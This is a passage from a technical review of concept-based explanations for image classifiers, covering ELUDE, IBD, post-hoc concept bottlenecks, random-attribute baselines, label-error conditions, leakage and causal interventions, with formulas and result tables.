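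Ramaswamy and colleagues counted how often each attribute was among the ten most important for a species. Buff eyes came first for both networks, appearing on the lists of 69 species for the bottleneck and 62 for the ordinary network. Nine of the ten most frequent attributes were the same for both. If both networks usually recognize the species correctly, explanations of their outputs will mostly describe how the species differ, so the shared attributes may reflect the birds in CUB more than either network.

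The bottleneck model allows a more direct check because its last layer gives each attribute a weight. For each species, Ramaswamy and colleagues compared the model's ten largest weights with ELUDE's ten largest. The two lists shared two attributes on average, compared with an expected 0.9 for two random lists of ten from the 112 attributes. ELUDE therefore recovered little of the model's known weighting, partly because the model multiplies its weights by attribute scores, while ELUDE multiplies its weights by attribute labels. Even a good fit could therefore produce different weights.

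The bottleneck's remainder seemed to encode species that the attributes missed, rather than additional attributes that someone could name. At rank 4, roadrunners had the highest values along one direction and scissor-tailed flycatchers the lowest, while rock wrens had the lowest values along another. The attributes alone had never matched the bottleneck on any of these birds.

### Fitting the scores

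IBD always reproduces the class score exactly, so how much the attributes account for is measured by the size of the remainder instead of by agreement with the classifier. Zhou and colleagues reported a mean remainder of 65.9% for a ResNet-50, which means the attributes account for 34.1%. A footnote in *ELUDE* mistakenly cites the 65.9% as the share that IBD explains.

The examples Zhou and colleagues chose as illustrations are more favourable. In a photograph of a living room, "wall" contributed 24.8% of the score, "sofa" 9.3% and "table" 6.3%, and the remainder was 40.2%.

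Some contributions in other images look odd. In a VGG16 network, "airplane" contributed to the class "crosswalk" and "sofa" to "market". Zhou and colleagues interpret these as signs that the network may be right for the wrong reasons. Inaccurate attribute vectors would also produce such contributions, and the probes for VGG16 were less accurate than those for either ResNet.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Neural Networks Semantically and Quantitatively*, approximated the score itself, with weights that change from image to image:

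$$s(x) \approx \sum_j \alpha_j(x)\, z_j(x) + b$$

Here $z_j(x)$ is an attribute score, and a second network with 152 layers computes the weights $\alpha_j(x)$. One experiment used 39 face attributes to explain a network's prediction of a 40th attribute, such as "young" or "heavy makeup". Across four such targets, the original network was right 90.2% of the time on average, and the explanation was right 85.9% of the time. The explanation's scores differed from the original network's by an average of 7.5% of the range of the original scores.

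If a single attribute score is nonzero, setting its weight to $(s(x) - b)/z_j(x)$ gives the exact score without any other attribute. The gap therefore depends on how well the second network learned its weights, though Chen and colleagues explain it by the limited capacity of the attributes. With fixed weights, as in ELUDE, a poor fit is much better evidence that the attributes are insufficient.

Chen and colleagues' results show that an explanation can fit a classifier well and still misjudge how much each attribute contributes. They explained animal classifiers in terms of body parts, with and without an extra term that guided the weights early in training. For VGG-16 networks, the unguided explanations were slightly more accurate, at 96.7% against 95.6%. In a test on dogs, they estimated each part's true contribution by removing its filters and recording the change in the score. Measured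 against these estimates, guidance nearly halved the error in the parts' contributions, from 0.164 to 0.089.

*UFO* (2023) compares labels with scores under the same procedure. Ramaswamy and colleagues allowed 16 attributes for the indoor–outdoor classifier and 32 for the larger ones, and measured the average distance between the explanation's outputs and the network's. For the 365-class network, they limited the comparison to the 20 classes most common in ADE20K. When they fitted the explanations to the full output, unbounded attribute scores came much closer than labels did:

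| Classifier | Distance with labels | Distance with unbounded scores |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor–outdoor | 4.20 | 0.93 |
| 16 groups | 2.95 | 1.26 |
| 365 scenes, 20 most common | 4.12 | 2.20 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues describe this as a trade-off in which explanations that are easier to understand are less faithful. Another reading is that the scores can carry more information than the attributes they are named after, so part of the improvement may be unrelated to those attributes. The pattern also failed in one case, when they fitted the indoor–outdoor explanations to the predicted class and the distance was 7.13 with labels and 15.08 with unbounded scores.

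These distances can't be converted into rates of agreement on the predicted class. Two lists of probabilities are never more than about 1.41 apart, so the outputs in the comparison must be unnormalized scores. Multiplying all of an explanation's scores by ten would leave every predicted class unchanged but could greatly increase the distance. An explanation fitted only to the predicted class isn't fitted to match the size of the network's scores, so its distance of 60.43 for the 365-class network, with labels, could occur with either good or poor agreement.

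### Accuracy on the true classes

Post-hoc concept bottlenecks have a different target, the true class. In their 2022 experiments, Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared an original model with a bottleneck that used attributes alone (PCBM) and one with a remainder (PCBM-h):

| Dataset | Measure | Original | Attributes alone | With remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | accuracy | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
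| CIFAR-100 | accuracy | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| COCO-Stuff, 20 objects | mean average precision | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 |
| CUB | accuracy | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| HAM10000, skin lesions | AUC | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| ISIC, skin lesions | AUC | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues write that the attributes alone performed comparably to the original model on every dataset except CIFAR-100. That is generous, given a loss of 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ISIC. More impressively, eight attributes from dermatology, such as "blue-whitish veil", came within two points of the original on HAM10000. Like the indoor–outdoor classifier, the HAM10000 model has only two classes, benign and malignant, so its decision depends on a single direction in feature space.

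The remainder recovered most of the lost performance, but a full linear layer could do this with almost any list of attributes, so the results for attributes alone are more informative.

None of these figures measures agreement with the original model. If two classifiers have accuracies $p$ and $q$ on the same images, their agreement lies between $p + q - 1$ and $1 - |p - q|$. On CIFAR-100, the original model and PCBM-h could agree on anywhere from 38% to 98% of images. Their agreement is probably towards the upper end, because both use the same features.

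The difference is clearest on birds. PCBM (Yuksekgonul and colleagues) and ELUDE each used a ResNet-18 trained on CUB and a list of 112 attributes. PCBM retained 96% of its network's accuracy (0.588 against 0.612), while ELUDE's attributes matched only 26.6% of its network's outputs. The target and the fitting images differed, but much of the gap probably comes from PCBM's use of graded scores instead of labels. The PCBM result alone might suggest that bird attributes explain almost everything such a network does.

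PCBM's scores may also mean something different on the images where the model uses them. For CIFAR-100, Yuksekgonul and colleagues learned the attribute vectors from Broden's photographs and applied them to CIFAR's tiny images. Schmalwasser and colleagues adapt a bound from the theory of learning across datasets to this problem:

$$J_{\text{task}} \le J_{\text{probe}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d + \Omega + \lambda$$

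The first two terms are the average errors of the attribute scores on the classifier's own images and on the probe dataset. The divergence $d$ measures how easily a simple classifier can tell the two sets of images apart. The term $\Omega$ accounts for the limited number of images, and $\lambda$ is the combined error of the best single rule for both sets. This combined error is small if the attribute means the same thing in each set.

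The bound is a useful warning when $d$ is moderate, but it is of little use for very different collections. If a simple classifier can separate the two sets perfectly, $d$ reaches its maximum of 2 and the bound on the error exceeds 1, the largest possible error for scores between 0 and 1. The attribute vectors could still work well in that case, but checking whether they do requires labels on the classifier's own images.

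### Attributes from text and language models

Few image collections have attribute labels, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues also took attributes from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts. For each class, they collected its parts, properties, materials and broader categories, and used CLIP's text vectors as attribute vectors. Without a remainder, accuracy rose from 0.777 to 0.833 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.520 to 0.600 on CIFAR-100. But the lists were also longer, with 206 and 527 attributes instead of 170. Some entries were also close to class names, such as "canine" for "dog", so the gain is not simply due to better descriptions of what the images show.

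More recent methods use language models to propose or name attributes, and some start from directions found in the network itself. Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, first train a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image features. For each direction it finds, a multimodal model describes the images with the highest values, and a language model turns the descriptions into candidate attributes and rates them. A greedy procedure then selects the attributes whose text vectors $c_j$ best reconstruct the image features:

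$$f(x) = \sum_j w_j(x)\, c_j + \epsilon(x)$$

Each image has only a limited number of nonzero coefficients $w_j(x)$. Gong and colleagues discard the error $\epsilon(x)$ and train a linear layer on the reconstructed features, so each class score is a weighted sum of the coefficients.

This model averaged 86.97% accuracy across 11 datasets, compared with 87.38% for a linear classifier on the original features. Earlier bottlenecks were much less accurate. On CIFAR-100, with CLIP's ResNet-50 features, the 2022 PCBM reached 56.00%, compared with 70.03% for this model and 70.10% for the linear classifier. On three of the datasets, accuracy nearly stopped improving at about 300 attributes, and even 50 gave reasonable results.

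The high accuracy shows that the text vectors reconstruct the features well, but an image may not have the attributes in its explanation, because the coefficients are chosen to reconstruct its feature vector. For example, one of the attributes that contributed most to "Tibetan terrier" was "a dark brown creature with black and white stripes", which does not describe that breed.

The choice of attributes is also a problem when explaining an existing classifier. Gong and colleagues instruct the language model to give high ratings only to attributes that are visible, help distinguish the classes and are free of shortcuts such as the background. If a classifier recognizes ducks by the water around them, the explanation should include "water", but this filter would tend to remove it. The filter makes sense for building a model that people will find reasonable.

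TextUnlock, described in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), comes closer to ELUDE's aim because it tries to reproduce the output of an existing classifier. It aligns the frozen classifier's features with text while preserving the original distribution over classes. Comparing an image's aligned features with an attribute's text then gives the attribute score, and the weights from attributes to classes also come from text, without further training. The alignment lowers accuracy by an average of 0.2 points, but this drop occurs before attributes replace the features, so it doesn't measure how much the attributes leave unexplained.

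De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, are less optimistic about attributes chosen in advance. They argue that such attributes may predict the classes poorly or be impossible to learn from the available images, and that bottlenecks built on them often fall well short of the original network once leakage is under control. Their remedy is to start from the classifier's own features:

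1. A sparse autoencoder splits the features into directions, and the researchers remove those that are almost never active.
2. GPT-4.1 names each direction after seeing ten images that activate it and ten that do not. It may not use class names.
3. The same model then labels up to about 1,000 images per attribute as showing it or not.
4. A new layer learns to predict these labels from the features, and a sparse linear layer predicts the true class from the new layer's outputs.

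A name is only a hypothesis about what a direction represents, so in the third step De Santis and colleagues train the new layer on labels for the named attribute instead of using the autoencoder's direction. This should make the name more accurate, but it also makes the explanation less faithful to the original network, whose direction may have responded to something slightly different.

De Santis and colleagues compare bottlenecks that use the same number of attributes per decision, since using more attributes allows more leakage. Their method was consistently more accurate than earlier ones in this comparison. Like PCBM, it predicts true classes, so its accuracy measures how good the new model is more than how well it agrees with the old one.

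All methods that rely on a model's labels inherit its mistakes. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that the pattern of these mistakes matters more than their number. Only random errors tend to cancel out over many images. If the labelling model marks "sky" whenever clouds appear, the fit will learn one direction for sky and clouds together, under the name "sky". Labelling more images with the same model won't correct this, because the new labels will repeat the error.

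## Controlled tests: changed images, random attributes and known truth

A good fit doesn't prove that the attributes in an explanation mean what their names suggest. Researchers can test whether they do by keeping the classifier fixed and changing one other thing: the probe images, the attributes, or the rule that turns attributes into classes.

### One classifier, two sets of images

Ramaswamy and colleagues explained one ResNet-18 with 365 scene classes twice, using 19,733 images from ADE20K and then 10,103 from Pascal. Their method resembled the first stage of ELUDE, a sparse fit from human labels to the network's predicted class. For ten randomly chosen scenes, they listed the attributes with the largest weights. Four of the ten were:

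| Scene | Explained with ADE20K | Explained with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tire, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |

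Both columns used the same network, so the differences come from the images, their labels and the fit. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20K images, which gives "dog" many more chances to enter a Pascal explanation. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible, while ADE20K's show whole bedrooms.

Network Dissection also gave 69 of 123 single units very different labels on ADE20K and Pascal (the paper's main text says 60). One unit was "pool table" on ADE20K and "horse" on Pascal. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether such units might respond to both objects, and found that only seven of the 69 passed the method's threshold for both labels. This check is weaker than it looks, because it tests the second label on a dataset where the object may be rare. A unit that responds to horses will score poorly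 for "horse" on images that contain hardly any.

The attribute vectors for 32 common attributes also differed between the datasets. Vectors from both datasets predicted their attributes well, with mean AUCs of around 90%, but the two vectors for the same attribute had a mean cosine similarity of only 0.087. (The text of the paper gives 0.078, which is the median.) The similarities ranged from −0.024 for "rock" to 0.267 for "ceiling". Two random vectors in a 512-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.04, positive or negative. Here 29 of the 32 values were positive, so the paired vectors were related, but only weakly.

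### How two good predictors can disagree

A linear rule has to respond to its attribute and also ignore everything else that varies in the images. Suppose that a sofa adds $(1, 0)$ to a network's two features. In one collection, the photographs also differ in lighting, which adds $n\,(1, 1)$ for some amount $n$. In another, the lighting is constant but the number of people varies, which adds $n\,(1, -1)$. Writing $a$ for the sofa label, the best vectors are

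$$(1,-1)\cdot(a+n,\; n) = a \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1,1)\cdot(a+n,\; -n) = a$$

The two vectors are perpendicular, and each predicts the label without error on its own collection. On the other collection, each gives $a + 2n$, which can be badly wrong.

*Navigating Neural Space* (2022) uses a similar two-feature model to show that a linear classifier's weight vector can differ from the direction in which an attribute changes the features. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) calls this direction the encoding direction, and the vector used to read the attribute from the features the decoding direction. In the sofa example, the encoding direction is $(1, 0)$ in both collections. If lighting and people are unrelated to sofas, subtracting the average features of images without a sofa from those of images with one would recover this direction from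 either collection. Comparing these differences would be a better test of whether the network represents sofas the same way in ADE20K and Pascal.

Redundant features can have the same effect. If two features both copy the sofa label, the vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are perpendicular but give identical scores on every image. The vector found may then depend on the fitting procedure. *Probing the Probes* (2025) points out that when a linear rule can separate the training images perfectly and the weights are not penalized, logistic regression has no finite best solution, and different optimizers can reach different directions. Ramaswamy and colleagues used a penalty, but they chose its strength by performance on held-out images, so it could differ between the datasets.

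A low cosine similarity therefore doesn't prove that two vectors detect different things. Applying both to the same images and correlating their scores would be more informative. But direction matters for IBD because the method rewrites each class's weights as a sum of attribute vectors. If two vectors for "sofa" are nearly perpendicular, the classes that IBD explains using "sofa" can depend on which vector it uses.

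Some of the disagreement may be sampling noise, especially since Pascal has only about half as many images. Explaining the classifier separately on two random halves of ADE20K would show how much of it is noise. The highest agreement an explanation can reach also differs between the datasets. When Ramaswamy and colleagues refitted the network's last layer on each, it reproduced 75.7% of the network's predictions on ADE20K and 63.7% on Pascal. The ADE20K figure helps judge ELUDE's explanation of a 365-class network, which passed 70% agreement at rank 64. That explanation was probably within six points of its ceiling, since the two papers used the same kind of network and the same number of ADE20K images.

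### Attributes without meaning

Schmalwasser and colleagues replaced named attributes with random ones. Each random attribute was a vector of random numbers, scaled to unit length, and its score was its dot product with the feature vector. They kept these vectors fixed and trained only a sparse linear layer to predict the true class from the scores. On bird photographs, two CIFAR datasets and a set of drawn shapes, accuracy rose with the number of random attributes and approached that of a classifier with all the features. Methods that used named attributes were only marginally more accurate than the method that used the same number of random ones.

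They explain this with a construction that is exact when the features lie in a linear subspace. Suppose that a network has $d$ features but that they vary in only $m$ independent directions. Then $f(x) = B\,h(x)$, where the columns of $B$ are those directions and $h(x)$ is a list of $m$ coordinates. The original class scores can be recovered as follows:

1. Take $K$ random readings of the features, $q(x) = P f(x)$, where $P$ is a random matrix with $K$ rows.
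2. Substitute for the features to get $q(x) = (PB)\,h(x)$. If $K \ge m$, the columns of $PB$ are independent with probability one.
3. The pseudoinverse of $PB$ therefore recovers the coordinates exactly: $h(x) = (PB)^{+} q(x)$.
4. Put these coordinates into the formula for the class score:

$$s_k(x) = w_k \cdot B\,(PB)^{+} q(x) + b_k$$

The result is a weighted sum of the random readings plus a constant, and it equals the network's own score on every image.

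For example, let $f = (h_1, h_2, h_1 + h_2)$, so that $m = 2$, and let the class score be $h_1 - h_2$. The arbitrary vectors $(1, 2, 1)$ and $(2, -1, 1)$ give the readings $q_1 = 2h_1 + 3h_2$ and $q_2 = 3h_1$, and the class score equals $-\tfrac{1}{3} q_1 + \tfrac{5}{9} q_2$. Someone could name the first reading "sky" and the second "bed", and the explanation would still match the network perfectly.

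Real features lie only approximately in a subspace. Schmalwasser and colleagues also consider features that lie on a curved surface of dimension $m$. The number of random readings needed to preserve distances on such a surface grows in proportion to $m$ but only logarithmically with $d$. Recovering the class scores may then require a nonlinear rule. In the worst case for the linear construction, $m$ equals $d$, and a ResNet-18 needs 512 readings.

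Because the construction reproduces the original scores, random attributes can pass tests of both accuracy and agreement with the network. An explanation based on attribute scores therefore needs a baseline with the same number of random directions. If the explanation does no better than this baseline, its fit is not evidence that the attribute names are right. The names may still be right, but showing this requires comparing the attribute scores directly with labels.

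### Drawn shapes with known attributes

Such a check is easiest when the true attributes are known. Each object in the Elements dataset has a shape, a colour and a texture, as in "red striped square". Schmalwasser and colleagues trained a small convolutional network to recognize objects in images containing several objects. They then froze the network and used its features to classify images of single objects.

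They learned the attribute vectors from four sets of images. For each set, they compared a layer fitted to the data, as in PCBM, with the correct rule for turning attribute scores into a class. Under that rule, an object belongs to "red striped square" if it is red, striped and square. The table also gives the average cosine similarity between the learned vectors and reference vectors from correctly labelled images of the final task.

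| Images used to learn the vectors | Similarity to reference | Attribute accuracy on the task | Class accuracy, fitted layer | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single objects, as in the task | 0.96 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Several objects, all with the attribute | 0.97 | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Several objects, at least one with it | 0.57 | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Abstract patterns with the attribute | 0.47 | 77% | 100% | 21% |

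The fitted layer was perfect in every row, even though the vectors from abstract patterns were wrong so often that applying the correct rule to them failed on 79% of images. The layer works as long as its inputs contain enough information, whether or not they match their names. Random directions can also provide enough information.

Average attribute accuracy was also a poor predictor of how well the correct rule did. The rule was almost perfect in the second row, where attribute accuracy was 70%, and did very badly in the last row, where it was 77%. The directions in the second row were nearly right, so the attribute errors probably came from misplaced thresholds, which do little harm if the rule compares scores with one another.

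The vectors transferred worse when the image sets differed more. Schmalwasser and colleagues measured the difference between each pair of sets with the divergence $d$ from their error bound. It had a correlation above 0.9 with the increase in attribute errors from one set to the other, and above 0.85 on real birds, where they compared CUB with Broden. Computing $d$ requires no attribute labels for the final task, so it is a practical warning sign for anyone borrowing attribute vectors from another dataset.

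### Random and systematic label errors

In a second set of tests, the images came from the task but the labels contained errors. Flipping 25% of the correct labels at random did little harm, as attribute accuracy and the accuracy of the correct rule both stayed at 98%. Labels from other models did far more harm. The correct rule was 54% accurate with labels from CLIP, 78% with labels from DINOv3, and 4% with labels from Grounding DINO, a detector that looks for objects described in words. Guessing would give about 3%. The fitted layer was still 99% or 100% accurate in every case, so its accuracy again failed to reveal the problem.

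Schmalwasser and colleagues derive a condition for label errors to be harmless. Let $\delta(x)$ be the difference between the label used for training and the correct one. The learned attribute vector is also the best one for the correct labels if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(x)\, f(x)\big] = 0$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over images. Errors that are unrelated to the features satisfy this condition. Systematic errors, such as marking "sky" whenever clouds appear, violate it because they rise and fall with the features.

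Random flips don't strictly satisfy the condition. A flip can only remove a label that is present or add one that is absent, so the errors are correlated with the attribute. The flips still leave the ideal boundary in place. If an image has the attribute with probability $p$, then after a random quarter of the labels are flipped, it has the label with probability $0.25 + 0.5p$, which is above one half exactly when $p$ is. The flips do reduce confidence, and with few images they could do harm by chance.

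The vectors learned from flipped labels identified the attributes almost perfectly, even though their similarity to the reference vectors was only 0.02, compared with 0.47 for the vectors from abstract patterns. So the low similarity between the ADE20K and Pascal vectors doesn't prove failure either.

Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest ranking labelling models by how strongly their errors correlate with the features, but their own results are a reason not to rely on this alone. Grounding DINO had the lowest average correlation (0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3), yet its labels led to by far the worst result under the correct rule. It often failed to detect the attributes at all. The vectors learned from its labels still had an attribute accuracy of 85%, probably because most attributes are absent from most images, so rarely detecting an attribute still gives the right answer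 most of the time.

Geometric shapes on a white background are unlike the photographs these models were trained on, so the error rates may not apply to photographs. The pattern carries over to some extent, since the errors of all three models also correlated significantly with the features on CUB.

### Leakage in concept bottlenecks

A fitted layer can exploit leakage, the extra class information in attribute scores, even when the scores are accurate. Researchers have studied this most in concept bottlenecks. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared three ways of training them:

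- In independent training, the class layer learns from human attribute labels, although it receives predicted attributes when the model is in use.
- In sequential training, the attribute predictor comes first, and the class layer then learns from its scores.
- In joint training, both parts learn together, so errors in the class can change how the network scores the attributes.

On CUB, the error in predicting the species was 24.0% for independent training, 24.3% for sequential and 19.9% for joint, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. The jointly trained model was only slightly better at predicting the attributes, with an error of 3.1% instead of 3.4%. Much of its advantage may therefore have come from other information in the scores.

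In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed that leakage doesn't require joint training. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and trained a network to score two attributes, "is a four" and "is a five". Both labels were 0 for every remaining image, so they contained no information. A second network then used the two scores to predict whether the digit was odd or even, and was right 69% of the time instead of the expected 50%. The scores still varied from image to image because some digits look more like a 4 than others, and this variation was related to the digit shown.

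Leakage can also make up for a missing attribute. In another experiment, the class depended on whether at least two of three independent yes-or-no attributes were present, but the bottleneck had only the first two. These determine the class when they agree, but the third decides it when they differ, so no rule based on the first two labels alone can be right more than 75% of the time. Jointly trained bottlenecks exceeded 90% accuracy. Each of their two scores predicted the missing attribute with an AUC of about 75%, where 50% is chance.

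Mahinpei and colleagues gave the model an extra unnamed feature meant to hold the missing attribute, much like the remainder in a hybrid explanation. The extra feature did not reliably learn the missing attribute, and the two named scores still contained information about it. ELUDE and PCBM-h avoid this particular problem by fixing their attributes before they fit the remainder.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. It rewards a score for containing all the information about its attribute but doesn't penalize it for containing anything else. They measured leakage using properties of the image that were not on the attribute list. If $N$ is such a property, $C$ the attribute labels and $Z$ the scores, their measure is

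$$\frac{H(N \mid C) - H(N \mid C, Z)}{H(N)}$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The ratio is the share of the uncertainty about $N$ that the scores remove beyond what the labels already remove. They also trained a stricter model with a penalty on any variation in a score that its attribute label doesn't explain.

| Dataset | Leakage, ordinary network | Leakage, bottleneck | Class accuracy, bottleneck | Class accuracy, strictest penalty |
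|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 35.0% | 28.1% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 45.5% | 18.1% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.8% | 18.5% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 3.8% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals (AwA2) | 1.5% | 1.4% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

In the first two datasets, the task was to name an object's shape from attributes that carry little information about it. The ordinary bottleneck was nearly perfectly accurate, and the strictest penalty removed both the measured leakage and most of the accuracy. Explaining the ordinary bottleneck in terms of its named attributes would therefore have been almost entirely wrong. On CUB and AwA2, the listed attributes were much more informative, and accuracy fell by only two to four points. Leakage may have been low there partly because a bird's listed attributes often determine its unlisted ones, so the scores could add little information to the labels.

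Extra information in the scores doesn't always affect the predicted class. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested several kinds of bottleneck on artificial images of robots and deliberately left foot shape out of the attribute list. One model, which represents each attribute by a list of numbers instead of a single score, encoded foot shape but made little use of it. Demonstrating leakage therefore requires measuring both what the scores contain and how the class layer uses it.

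Leakage and inaccurate attributes are separate problems. In the first row of the Elements table, the attribute vectors made no errors on the task, yet Schmalwasser and colleagues found that the fitted layer used other information in the scores. The correct rule, by definition, uses none of that information, but it fails when the attributes are wrong.

### What human labels prevent

An explanation fitted on human 0/1 labels, such as the first stage of ELUDE, has no attribute vectors that could point in the wrong direction and no graded scores that could leak how much a digit resembles a 4. In the experiment with the missing fours and fives, the labels would have given exactly 50% accuracy. On MPI3D, a bottleneck variant that reduced its scores to yes-or-no values had a class accuracy of 24.2%, close to the strictest model's 24.9%. The absence of leakage also helps explain why ELUDE's labels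 reproduced so few outputs of a bird bottleneck that used graded scores.

Labels can still carry class information unrelated to their names. Mahinpei and colleagues defined random attributes by cutting the space of digit images with random flat boundaries and recording the side on which each image fell. From these attributes, they predicted whether a digit was odd or even, using either the 0/1 labels or a network's graded scores for them:

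| Number of random attributes | Accuracy with 0/1 labels | Accuracy with graded scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Labels leaked less than scores and levelled off sooner, but 78% is far above the 50% expected from guessing. The result applies less directly to ELUDE for two reasons. The class predictor was a nonlinear network, and the coefficients that defined each boundary were all between 0 and 1, so every attribute partly measured the amount of ink in the image. These random attributes therefore carry some information about the digit, since a 1 usually contains less ink than a 0.

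A linear rule on labels can also succeed with meaningless names if the labels are the same for every image of a class. Koh and colleagues cleaned CUB's noisy annotations by majority vote within each species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings". The labels then form a code for the species. Eight yes-or-no attributes have 256 possible combinations, enough to give each of 200 species its own code $a_k$, and the score

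$$\sum_j (2a_{kj} - 1)\,a_j - \sum_j a_{kj}$$

is zero when an image's labels $a$ match the code of species $k$ and negative otherwise. Eight arbitrary labels would therefore identify every species perfectly. Labels given to each image separately, without a majority vote, make this much harder.

Explanations still depend on the probe dataset when the labels come from humans, since the contrasting explanations of "corn field" and "hockey arena" came from fits on human labels. Human labels can also contain systematic errors. If annotators regularly overlook small lamps in cluttered rooms, the weight for "lamp" will partly reflect how tidy the room is.

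Adding a remainder to the explanation also removes the protection against leakage, because the remainder uses the network's features directly. One could test how much the names contribute by replacing ELUDE's attributes with the same number of random yes-or-no attributes, each as frequent as the one it replaces, and fitting them without a remainder. Random attributes computed from the network's own features would be a demanding baseline, since they might match the network better than human labels do. Computing them from the pixels, as in the digit experiment, would give an easier baseline.

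## Interventions: what happens when an attribute is changed

Suppose an explanation gives "bed" a weight of 4.2 for the class "bedroom". We can read the weight as a description: photographs with a bed tend to get a higher bedroom score than similar photographs without one. We can also read it causally, to mean that adding a bed to a photograph and changing nothing else would raise the score by 4.2. Anyone who wants to predict how a classifier will behave on unusual images, or to correct it, needs the causal reading.

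Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the causal effect of an attribute on a class score as

$$\mathbb{E}\big[s_k(x) \mid do(a_j = 1)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[s_k(x) \mid do(a_j = 0)\big]$$

The symbol $do$ means setting the attribute rather than selecting images that have it. For ELUDE, only the sign and relative size of the effects are comparable with the weights, because a fit to predicted classes doesn't reproduce the scale of the network's scores.

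Changing an attribute affects the predicted class, not the true one. Putting a bed in a picture of a kitchen doesn't turn the kitchen into a bedroom, but it may change the network's output. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025) state in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* that the image causes the prediction, but that it rarely makes sense to treat the image as a cause of the true attribute. Yuksekgonul and colleagues warn that the weights of their post-hoc bottlenecks may not reflect causal effects.

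### Why a good fit is not enough

Take a network whose bedroom score rises by 4.2 when a pillow is visible and does not respond to beds at all. Of 100 photographs, 48 show a bed and a pillow, 48 show neither, two show only a bed and two show only a pillow. If the attribute list includes "bed" but not "pillow", the best weight for "bed" is the difference between the average scores with and without a bed:

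$$4.2 \times \tfrac{48}{50} - 4.2 \times \tfrac{2}{50} \approx 3.9$$

The true effect of adding a bed is zero. Collecting more photographs in the same proportions would not change the answer.

Listing both attributes helps, but the weights remain imprecise. The 96 photographs in which the attributes agree determine only the sum of the two weights, and the four exceptions determine how to divide it. If other contents of the pictures make scores vary with a standard deviation of 2, each weight has a standard error of about 1.0, compared with 0.4 if all four combinations were equally common. Without any exceptions, the weights (4.2, 0), (0, 4.2) and (2.1, 2.1) for bed and pillow would fit equally well and have the same sparsity penalty, but they predict that adding a bed raises the score by 4.2, 0 and 2.1 respectively.

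Researchers can intervene at four points, and each answers a different question:

| Change | Held fixed | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the image | the whole network | whether the attribute affects the output |
| Move the feature vector | the last layer | how the last layer responds to a direction |
| Correct an attribute score | the weights and usually the remainder | whether a person's correction improves the prediction |
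| Edit a weight | the images and their scores | whether a different rule works better |

Only editing the image tests the causal reading from start to finish, since the other three skip the layers that turn pixels into features.

### Editing the image

Generative models have made such edits much easier. *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024) measures an attribute's effect as the average difference in classifier score between edited and unedited images. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) automates the experiments with an agent that writes editing instructions, has an image model carry them out, and compares the classifier's scores. Plotting these score changes against an explanation's weights would directly test whether the weights can be read as causal effects.

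An editor may change more than the requested attribute, for example by adding pillows along with the bed. Whether this is an error depends on the question. Bjøru and colleagues use a causal model of the attributes to determine which others should change as a consequence. Their measure is the probability of sufficiency,

$$P\big(\hat{y}_{do(a=1)} = 1 \mid a = 0,\ \hat{y} = 0\big)$$

For beds, this is the probability that adding a bed would change the network's output to "bedroom", given an image that has no bed and that the network puts in another class. Unlike a weight, this probability depends on how close the images are to the class boundary. Adding an attribute with a weight of 4.2 changes few predictions if the score for most images would have to rise by 10 to cross it. The method has been demonstrated on classifiers of celebrity faces.

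*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) builds the classifier into the image generator through a layer of attributes, which then guide the edits. The method doesn't need a separate classifier that works on noisy images. However, its counterfactuals are for the built-in classifier, so it is less useful for explaining an existing network.

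Removing an attribute from the image can also reveal where its influence goes. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, paired each image with a copy that lacked one cue, such as the water behind a bird. They ran both through the network and, at one layer at a time, replaced the values at the cue's location with those from the copy. If $x'$ is the copy and $s^{(l)}$ the class score after a replacement at layer $l$, the share of the cue's effect that the replacement removes is

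$$W_l = \frac{s(x) - s^{(l)}}{s(x) - s(x')}$$

The replacement removed most of the effect in early layers but little in late layers, because by then the cue's influence had spread to other locations. Replacing the values at every location would undo the influence completely, since it would reproduce the copy's score. But this spread is a reason to distrust the locations in IBD's heatmaps, since some of the water's effect may appear on the bird.

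### Moving the feature vector

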